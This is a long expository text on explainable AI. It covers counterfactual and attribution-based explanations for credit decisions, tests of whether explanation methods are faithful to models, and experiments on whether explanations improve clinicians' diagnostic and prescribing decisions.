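The suggestion that the judges made in CK's case resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed for meeting the GDPR's requirements. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have produced a different decision. As an invented example, suppose a lender calculates

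score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant earning 40,000 with two missed payments scores 2.

| Applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40,000, two missed payments | 8 − 6 = 2 | Refused |
| Income 40,000, one missed payment | 8 − 3 = 5 | Approved |
| Income 55,000, two missed payments | 11 − 6 = 5 | Approved |

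The lender can tell the applicant that one fewer missed payment, or an income of 55,000, would have been enough. If the applicant really missed only one payment, they know that the lender's record is wrong and that correcting it would get them the loan.

Nobody has to understand the whole model to produce this explanation. A program searches altered versions of the application for one that passes, usually the closest one, which is the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) among those scoring at least 5. Here x is the real application and d measures how different the two are. Unlike LIME, the method doesn't need to approximate the model, because the lender can run the altered application through the model itself to confirm that it passes.

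Someone still has to decide what "closest" means. A common approach divides each change by the amount that the input typically varies between applicants. If incomes vary by 20,000 and missed payments by one, an income change of 15,000 counts as 0.75 and a change of one missed payment counts as 1, so the program reports the income. If incomes vary by only 10,000, the same income change counts as 1.5 and the program reports the missed payment. Neither calculation accounts for what the applicant could do. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and by the time it drops off the record the lender may be using a different model.

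A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee that an applicant who exceeds its target will be approved. In this formula, anyone who passes with an income of 55,000 would also pass with 60,000. A black box might approve the lower income and refuse the higher one, and an applicant who worked towards a higher income would have no warning. The lender could prevent this by building the model so that more income never lowers the score, one of the constraints Rudin recommends. So a lender can explain one past decision without understanding the model, but it needs to know more about the model's general behaviour before giving advice that people can plan around.

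### When a true reason hides a more important one

Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but subtracts another 3 points for certain postcodes. An applicant in one of them earns 40,000, has one missed payment and scores 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. They would have passed if they lived outside those postcodes. The lender can truthfully say that the applicant would also have passed with no missed payments, or with an income of 55,000. Both statements leave out the postcode deduction, which the applicant would most want to challenge if the postcodes closely track race.

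The American method for choosing reasons handles this case better. Suppose that applicants who barely pass earn 34,000 on average and lose an average of 1.5 points for missed payments and 0.3 for their postcode. The refused applicant lost 3 points on each, which is 1.5 more than average for missed payments and 2.7 more for the postcode, so the lender would have to list the postcode first. A counterfactual about missed payments alone would probably also be insufficient in Europe, because the Court of Justice requires that people can understand which of their data a company used.

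Neither rule helps if the lender's model doesn't use postcodes but infers much the same thing from, say, thirty facts about where people shop. If each fact lowers the applicant's score by a tenth of a point, together they lower it by the same 3 points, yet none of them looks like a principal reason. The refusal letter could leave them all out and still be accurate.

Finding this fault requires comparing results across groups, which no individual applicant can do. Vredenburgh argues that a suspicious statistical pattern in such comparisons should oblige an institution to justify its procedure. American credit regulation has moved the other way. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026 the regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Lenders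 must still write the letters, but a letter to one applicant doesn't show how results differ across groups.

### Forecasts addressed to a population

A storm forecast for a city isn't a decision about any particular person. Residents have no rule to satisfy and no personal record to correct, and the GDPR and the credit rules don't apply. They have good reason to want a reliable forecast, but the argument from self-advocacy gives them little claim to know how a neural network produced it.

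This changes when an authority uses a forecast to exercise power. If a council bans building on certain streets because of a flood model, the people affected can't avoid the decision, and they have an interest in influencing the rule as well as obeying it. Vredenburgh's account covers such cases. American agencies that propose a new rule must publish their reasons so that the public can comment, and they owe those reasons to the public as a whole. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues similarly in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

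These residents mostly need to know about the council's choices, such as how likely a flood must be before it bans building and how it weighed the cost to owners. They can debate these choices without knowing how the flood model works internally. But if two credible models put the boundary on different sides of a street, residents can't argue effectively for either without knowing which assumptions differ between the models. When an insurer uses a wildfire score to set the premium for a single house, the owner is in much the same position as a refused borrower, because the record may be wrong and the owner has a rule to meet.

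## Do explanation methods describe the model correctly?

People who want explanations because a goal is incomplete, or because affected people are owed reasons, need those explanations to be faithful to the model. A refused borrower given a false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, and a developer misled by a false explanation may miss a fault that the test score also missed. Doubts about faithfulness are the main reason critics such as Rudin distrust post hoc explanations.

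### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work, or part of it, using the explanation. Researchers measure the result, such as whether doctors catch more errors, and compare it with the result when experts use explanations written by people. This gives the most direct evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, but experts' time is expensive.

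In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. These studies are cheaper and can isolate one factor, such as time pressure. Asking people to pick the better explanation measures only which one they prefer, and they may prefer a false one. Asking them to predict the output is a better test of faithfulness, because people with a wrong idea of the model should make worse predictions.

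*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the same idea by having an evaluator use each explanation to predict what the model will do in new situations. The resulting score is useful mainly for comparing methods under the same evaluator. According to the paper, a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the explanation's statements are true.

In functionally grounded evaluation, a program calculates a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs a model uses, without testing people. This costs little and suits immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. But a good result shows only that the method does well on the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want experiments with people first, to establish that the proxy tracks what people can understand. For example, researchers often assume that decision trees are interpretable, yet many of Bell and colleagues'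 participants misread them.

Most research on faithfulness uses formal tests, partly because people can't judge by eye whether an explanation matches what a network computes.

### Matching the predictions

One measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation model gives the same output as the original model. Rudin points out that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten. Even in the other nine, the two models may use different features to reach the same output.

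Rudin imagines a rearrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Suppose a simpler model labels people high-risk if they have at least three prior arrests. In an invented set of 500 Black and 500 white defendants, 450 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white defendants meet that condition, a much stronger correlation than real data would show. An explanation model that labels every Black defendant high-risk and every white defendant low-risk agrees with the original on 900 of the 1,000 people. Its fidelity is 90%, but it wrongly presents the predictions as based on race instead of prior arrests.

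Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the race term may have compensated for a curve that the linear model couldn't fit. Rudin's argument concerns only how COMPAS works, not whether its errors fall more heavily on one group.

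Editing the records would show which feature the model uses in the invented case. Rerunning the model after changing only the race entry changes no labels, but changing three arrests to two does change the label. Ordinary fidelity doesn't detect the difference because it compares the models only on real people, among whom race and arrests are correlated.

### Saliency maps from randomised networks

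In an influential early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal once they are randomized.

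Plain sensitivity maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative sensitivities as it works back through the layers, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training.

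The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its sensitivity. Integrated gradients averages the sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. When the researchers randomised the network, a bird was still visible in both kinds of map. But the maps also give each pixel a sign, which indicates whether it counts for or against the label. The signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, which someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

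The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the check as a necessary condition. It isn't sufficient, because a method that drew a different meaningless pattern for every network would also pass. Researchers still use the check on newer designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

A saliency map can also be accurate and still explain very little. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps of one photograph of a dog, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why those parts favour a dog over a flute.

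### When methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 (84%) had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule for resolving conflicts or no method at all. This widely quoted figure is based on 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring a favourite method, five didn't know what to do, and two measured fidelity. The result is a reason for concern about practice in 2022, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how common the problem is.

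The researchers also directly measured how much six explanation methods disagreed. For a network trained on seven facts about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

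Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 3A + B, and for one person A is 1 and B is 10. Raising A by one adds 3 to the score and raising B by one adds 1, so a sensitivity method ranks A first. Relative to a baseline of zero, A contributes 3 points and B contributes 10, so a contribution method ranks B first. Both rankings are correct, and Krishna and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the defendant data, methods of the same type agreed with each other, but the two types disagreed strongly.

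Participants who had to choose between conflicting explanations often picked the one that matched their intuition. This defeats the purpose of using explanations to find unexpected faults. In the pneumonia project, anyone choosing this way would have rejected the explanation showing that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove accuracy either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more, so developers can adjust the level of agreement. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting at least one method based on sensitivities and one based on altering the image. They treat agreement as added support, and they suggest that a pathologist look again when the methods disagree.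 This is sensible as long as the user knows which disagreements arise because the methods address different questions, as with A and B above.

### What attributions can't reveal

Mathematical results partly explain why explanation methods can describe a model incorrectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. First, the credits assigned to the inputs must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's credit must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

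Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives one applicant a 60% chance of approval, compared with an average of 50% for all applicants. Income must then get a credit of +10 points. But this credit doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant, because the model's curve could be rising, flat or falling at their current income.

Bilodeau and colleagues studied flexible models with many inputs, including ordinary neural networks. They proved that for any credit assigned to an input and any behaviour near a given case, some such model has both. Someone who sees only the credit therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing when predicting what a change to that input would do.

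The theorem covers every model in a class, but attributions might work better on the models people actually train. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all, then checked these predictions by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

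This doesn't make Shapley values incorrect, because they divide up a prediction, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect reliance on a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, as long as the model's output can't change too abruptly.

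*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) later gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain, and complete, meaning that it has no ties. If two inputs carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would have to differ between the two models, so it wouldn't be stable.

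Of 77 public data sets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. If a credit model were retrained 20 times, SHAP might rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions over at least 25 models, which reduces such reversals to below 1% and produces a tie where two inputs are interchangeable.

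Averaging across the 25 models suits a scientist who wants to know which inputs carry information, but it suits a refusal letter only if the lender also averages the models to make its decisions. If the lender uses a single model that relies on income, then income is the true reason for the refusal, even though another training run would have produced a model that relies on something else. The instability is a good argument against choosing a lending model so arbitrarily, but it doesn't make the letter inaccurate.

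### Climate data with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network, which limits all these tests. Researchers often delete the inputs a method rates highly and measure how much the prediction worsens. This can show that one method beats another, but even the best method may have missed the most important inputs.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, got around this by inventing a climate whose rules they knew. They generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells and with the same correlations between places as real observations. Each map produced one number, standing for something like a region's rainfall, according to the formula

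y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

xᵢ is how far cell i is from its normal temperature, and Cᵢ is a piecewise linear function, so warming and cooling can have effects of different sizes. Every Cᵢ is zero at the normal temperature, so the correct attribution for a cell is Cᵢ(xᵢ). If a warm patch adds 0.4 to y and a cold patch subtracts 0.1, an accurate method should return +0.4 and −0.1.

The researchers trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and compared each method's output with the correct attributions on the rest. They used that many maps so that the network would follow the formula almost perfectly. Otherwise, a method that described the network correctly would look wrong whenever the network departed from the formula. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the group's finding that input times gradient closely matched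 the correct attributions.

The correct attributions are known because the formula has no interactions between cells. When two factors matter only in combination, as with some of the risk in the earlier Shapley example, there are several defensible ways to divide the credit between them. The real climate has such interactions, so success on this benchmark is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on real climate data.

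In a second benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) trained a network of the kind that detects shapes in images to judge whether circles or squares covered more of a picture. It was right more than 99% of the time. Every circle pixel should count as evidence for "circles" and every square pixel as evidence against. Some explanation methods couldn't distinguish evidence for from evidence against. Others produced noisy sensitivities, which tends to happen in deep networks.

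Methods that multiply by the input also assigned zero importance to any input with a value of zero. On a map of temperature differences from normal, a place at its normal temperature has a value of zero, so these methods give it no importance even if the network relies on its being normal. A forecaster could wrongly conclude that the network ignored that place.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared explanation methods without assuming a known correct explanation. They used two networks that identified the decade from a simulated map of one year's global temperatures. One was fully connected and processed the map as a plain list of numbers, while the other was convolutional and detected local patterns. The researchers scored each method on five properties, where 0 meant no better than a random explanation and 1 meant perfect.

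One of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the network's output among the units that produced it, layer by layer, back to the grid cells.

| Property | What a good explanation should do | Which methods did well |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Change little when the map changes slightly | All scored 0.85 to 0.93 on the fully connected network; a mixed form of LRP was best on the convolutional one |
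| Faithfulness | Rate highly the cells whose removal changes the prediction | Input times gradient, integrated gradients and standard LRP, at up to about 0.6 on the fully connected network |
| Randomisation | Change when the network's weights become random | Sensitivity methods, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the map |
| Complexity | Concentrate on a few cells | Contribution methods, by a small margin |
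| Localisation | Highlight a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic | None did well; a form of LRP that counts only positive evidence was best on one network and second worst on the other |

No method won overall, mainly because contribution methods were more faithful and sensitivity methods responded more to randomised weights. Results also depended on the type of network. The two measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results for sensitivity methods, which beat random explanations on one and did worse than them on the other. Bommer and colleagues would choose standard LRP for the fully connected network, and suggest adding a sensitivity method to show what LRP misses.

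The five properties aren't equally good evidence that an explanation is correct. Localisation measures whether a map highlights the region researchers expected, and Bommer and colleagues accept that the low scores may mean they chose the wrong region. Short explanations score better on complexity, but if a network uses the whole globe, a map with three bright spots misrepresents it. Only faithfulness and randomisation test the link between the explanation and the network, so a high average across all five could hide a poor score on the two that matter most here.

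*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests explanation methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses conflicts between measures of faithfulness. *DeepFaith* (2025) combines several faithfulness measures into one objective and trains a model to produce explanations that score well on it. This may give better explanations, but the measures used in training are no longer an independent check, so the explanations would need a separate test.

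### When an explanation is good enough

How accurate an explanation must be depends on what happens if it is wrong. A developer looking for faults can use a rough method, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. For example, if an explanation suggests that a network relies on a hospital's watermark, the developer can remove the watermark from many images and see whether the predictions change. The greater risk is that the method misses a fault. Researchers can estimate that risk by planting known faults in some models and counting how often the method finds them. They can also test the method on models without planted faults to see how often it reports faults that aren't there.

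A loan refusal letter has to be accurate for the individual applicant, who relies on that one explanation. A method that names the right factors for 90% of applicants would still mislead 1,000 out of every 10,000. The lender should check each letter by changing the factors it names and recalculating the score with the model used for the decision. The lender should also test the factors the letter leaves out, because a letter can give a true reason and omit a more important one.

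Suppose an explanation method indicates that a network relies on the North Atlantic to recognise a decade. Before accepting this as a scientific claim, researchers should first check that the method recovers known answers on artificial data resembling the real problem, then that the pattern persists in retrained networks and that altering the North Atlantic affects the predictions more than altering other regions of the same size. These tests would show only what the networks use, and physics and observations would still be needed to establish whether the region matters in the real climate.

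In medicine, Innani and colleagues propose matching the evidence for an explanation's faithfulness to the risk of the application. Looking at heat maps may be enough for software that sorts slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk uses should require measuring faithfulness, and high-risk uses should require several methods and consistent explanations across hospitals and scanners. They found few studies that approach the highest standard, and regulators haven't specified what evidence would be sufficient. They also cite a panel of 37 experts who rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended.

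Formal tests can rule out a bad explanation, but a faithful one may still be too long or too technical for the person who has to use it. To find out, researchers need to have people make real decisions with and without the explanation, which is the kind of evaluation Doshi-Velez and Kim rate most highly.

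## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

If explanations help people use a model well, people who see an explanation with the prediction should accept good advice and reject bad advice more often than people who see only the prediction. Researchers have tested this mainly on doctors, in experiments close to the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim consider most direct. The gains have usually been small, and explanations have rarely helped people notice that a model was wrong.

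### Why the comparison must be with the prediction alone

An experiment that compares doctors using an explained model with doctors working unaided can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada to judge from brain scans whether a tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing a neural network's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a saliency map. The map therefore added 0.8 percentage points of the 6-point improvement.

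Overall accuracy can also hide what an explanation does. Suppose a model is right with probability p, a doctor follows its correct advice with probability a, and the doctor replaces its wrong advice with the right answer with probability c. The doctor's accuracy is then

p × a + (1 − p) × c.

In this invented example, an explanation makes doctors more trusting:

| | Correct advice followed (a) | Wrong advice corrected (c) | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
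|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 90% | 40% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Prediction and explanation | 96% | 20% | 80.8% | 65.6% |

With the better model, the explanation seems slightly useful, although doctors correct only half as many mistakes. If the model does worse at another hospital, the same explanation lowers accuracy by more than four points.

An experiment that includes only good advice can't detect this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases where the advice was correct. Any explanation that persuaded people to agree with the system would have improved their accuracy.

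### Experiments on doctors

Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to grade 25 scans each. For each scan, they could revise their grade after seeing the network's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map that explained it. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points after they saw the map, or a fifth of a scan per person, which could easily be chance. An unfaithful explanation method is an unlikely reason for this result, because the researchers compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad as the best match to the network's decision process.

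The neurosurgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the network, and they ended up about as accurate as the network, which was right on 88% of the scans. The maps highlighted parts of the scan without identifying any clinical feature or providing a reason, so they were little help in spotting a mistake. The maps may also have had less effect because people had already committed to an answer twice before seeing one.

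Explanations in dermatologists' own terms have had somewhat better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that describes recognised visual signs and marks where they appear on the skin. Dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more with these explanations than with predictions alone, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

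The group then ran a second study using a more accurate model that displayed only its most confident explanation. They dropped the questions about trust and confidence. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report that the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

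Each dermatologist judged 16 images, half of them melanomas and half moles, so the gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per person. They also saw the explanations only on their second look at the same images. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but a second look might still help. Randomising the order would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of looking twice.

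*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, from a trial of written explanations. The trial randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three each received a different type of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model: its standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

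Radiologists who saw the standard answer scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those working alone, and those who saw the list scored 2.5 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than the standard-answer group (95% confidence interval for the latter difference, 0.3 to 14.2).

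Part of that lead may come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also raised the share of its diagnoses that were correct from 75% to 80%. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this last check discards the cases where support made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, so it can't show that the reasoning had no effect, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

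Treatment decisions are harder to score because there may be no agreed right answer. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, therefore measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For each case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or those suggestions with the most important inputs.

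The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml when it came with an explanation, so the explanation didn't make the advice more persuasive. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by how useful people say they are.

### When the model is wrong

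Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, they counted agreement with the first.

| GPT-4's output | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
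| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists evaluate the advice critically. The comparison with the list fits this conclusion, since the list seems to have led many radiologists to accept a wrong diagnosis. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the standard answer. They also agreed with 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so they may not have been relying on the reasoning much. These rates are rough, since GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only 4 of the 20 cases.

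A larger experiment used deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see predictions with or without explanations. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw three cases with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a biased one.

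Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

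According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had evidence that something was wrong with the advice but mostly did not act on it.

A wrong explanation may also mislead people. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians choose insulin doses for 40 patients and compared their choices with an expert panel's. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 when they saw the model's suggested dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

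For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations, so that inputs such as blood sugar and weight were paired with the wrong contributions. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially among junior doctors. This suggests that the doctors were reading the explanations, but that junior doctors did not reliably discard the bad ones. The study was small, and its measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't establish how much the doses got worse.

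Models that are interpretable by design can cause similar problems. In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's inputs and weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a simple model with two inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But people who saw a model's inputs and weights were less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

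This is evidence against the assumption that a readable model automatically protects its users. But the participants were not property experts, and the task was brief. A specialist who uses the same small model every week might learn where it fails.

### How good the evidence is

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which people, nearly always clinicians, evaluated explanations. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten or fewer evaluators, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk.

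Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but this count greatly overstates the support for explanations themselves because some of those studies compared explained predictions with no AI. For example, the reviewers cite Jin and colleagues' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of it came from the prediction.

The eight better studies are less encouraging. Several measured opinions or understanding, and one recruited people without medical expertise. The review describes effects on clinicians' diagnoses for three of them, including the brain-scan study. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency doctors used a model with heat maps on real chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and didn't change their diagnoses.

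Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. By contrast, 24 of 33 studies found that explanations increased trust or confidence, which is an improvement only if people had been rejecting good advice.

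Research outside medical imaging has found similar results. Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) and found that people did better with explained predictions than with no AI, but no better than with predictions alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI did not significantly change that result.

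When the average effect is close to zero, some explanations may still be useful, but anyone who wants to rely on a particular one to prevent errors needs evidence that it does so.

### Why results differ

One likely reason is that explanations vary in how much they give the user to check. A heat map on a skin photograph shows which areas influenced a network's output, but the dermatologist has to guess which features in those areas mattered. Chanda and colleagues warned in 2024 that this invites confirmation bias. If the highlighted area contains a real sign of melanoma, the dermatologist will assume that the network used it, when it may have used a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. If the system names the sign, the dermatologist can look for it and disagree.

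Three small studies of prostate scans support this explanation. In two of them, ten radiologists gained little from attribution maps and criticised them for highlighting the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists had good results with an interactive system that gave explanations in clinical terms. The studies differed in other ways too, so they are suggestive at best. The experiment with biased models also shows that a clinician who sees a highlighted bone must still realise that it is a reason to distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia.

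Another possibility is that most explanations support only the model's answer. Ud Din and colleagues describe two small studies of alternatives. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases. Accuracy improved in both, and these were the two studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice. Both approaches deserve larger trials, especially since 37 of the 51 studies examined attribution methods and only 11 used examples.

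Expertise has no consistent effect on how explanations change people's decisions. In the insulin study, junior doctors gained most from good explanations and lost most from faulty ones, as we would expect if they had less knowledge to check the explanations against. In the first dermatology study, people with more experience of examining skin under magnification benefited more. The second found no relationship between benefit and years of experience.

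Time matters because checking an explanation takes effort. In the second dermatology study, people looked back and forth more when they disagreed with the model, whether or not it gave an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the standard answer shrank to 2.5 points once they adjusted for decision time and for the length of the outputs and replies. That adjustment may remove part of the real benefit, since an explanation would work by giving people more to read and think about. But these radiologists had unlimited time, which few clinics can offer.

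Some experiments also include few model errors, which leaves little chance for explanations to help. Jin and colleagues' network was wrong on three of the 25 scans, so each neurosurgeon had at most three opportunities to reject bad advice. A study of error detection needs many more wrong predictions than a model usually makes. But if researchers add too many, participants may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

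### Help for developers and auditors

In all these experiments, people used explanations to decide about one case at a time. Developers and auditors can instead examine thousands of explanations, look for a pattern and test it by altering the inputs. In the experiment with biased models, each clinician saw only three biased predictions. An auditor who saw the model highlight bone in hundreds of elderly patients would be much more likely to recognise the fault, and could withdraw the model before any clinician used it.

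That explanations didn't improve decisions at the bedside is therefore weak evidence against Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument, which is largely about finding faults that nobody thought to measure. The doctors in the pneumonia project had time to discuss the asthma rule and weren't treating a patient while they did so. But the experiments don't support the argument either, because nobody in them was searching a model for faults.

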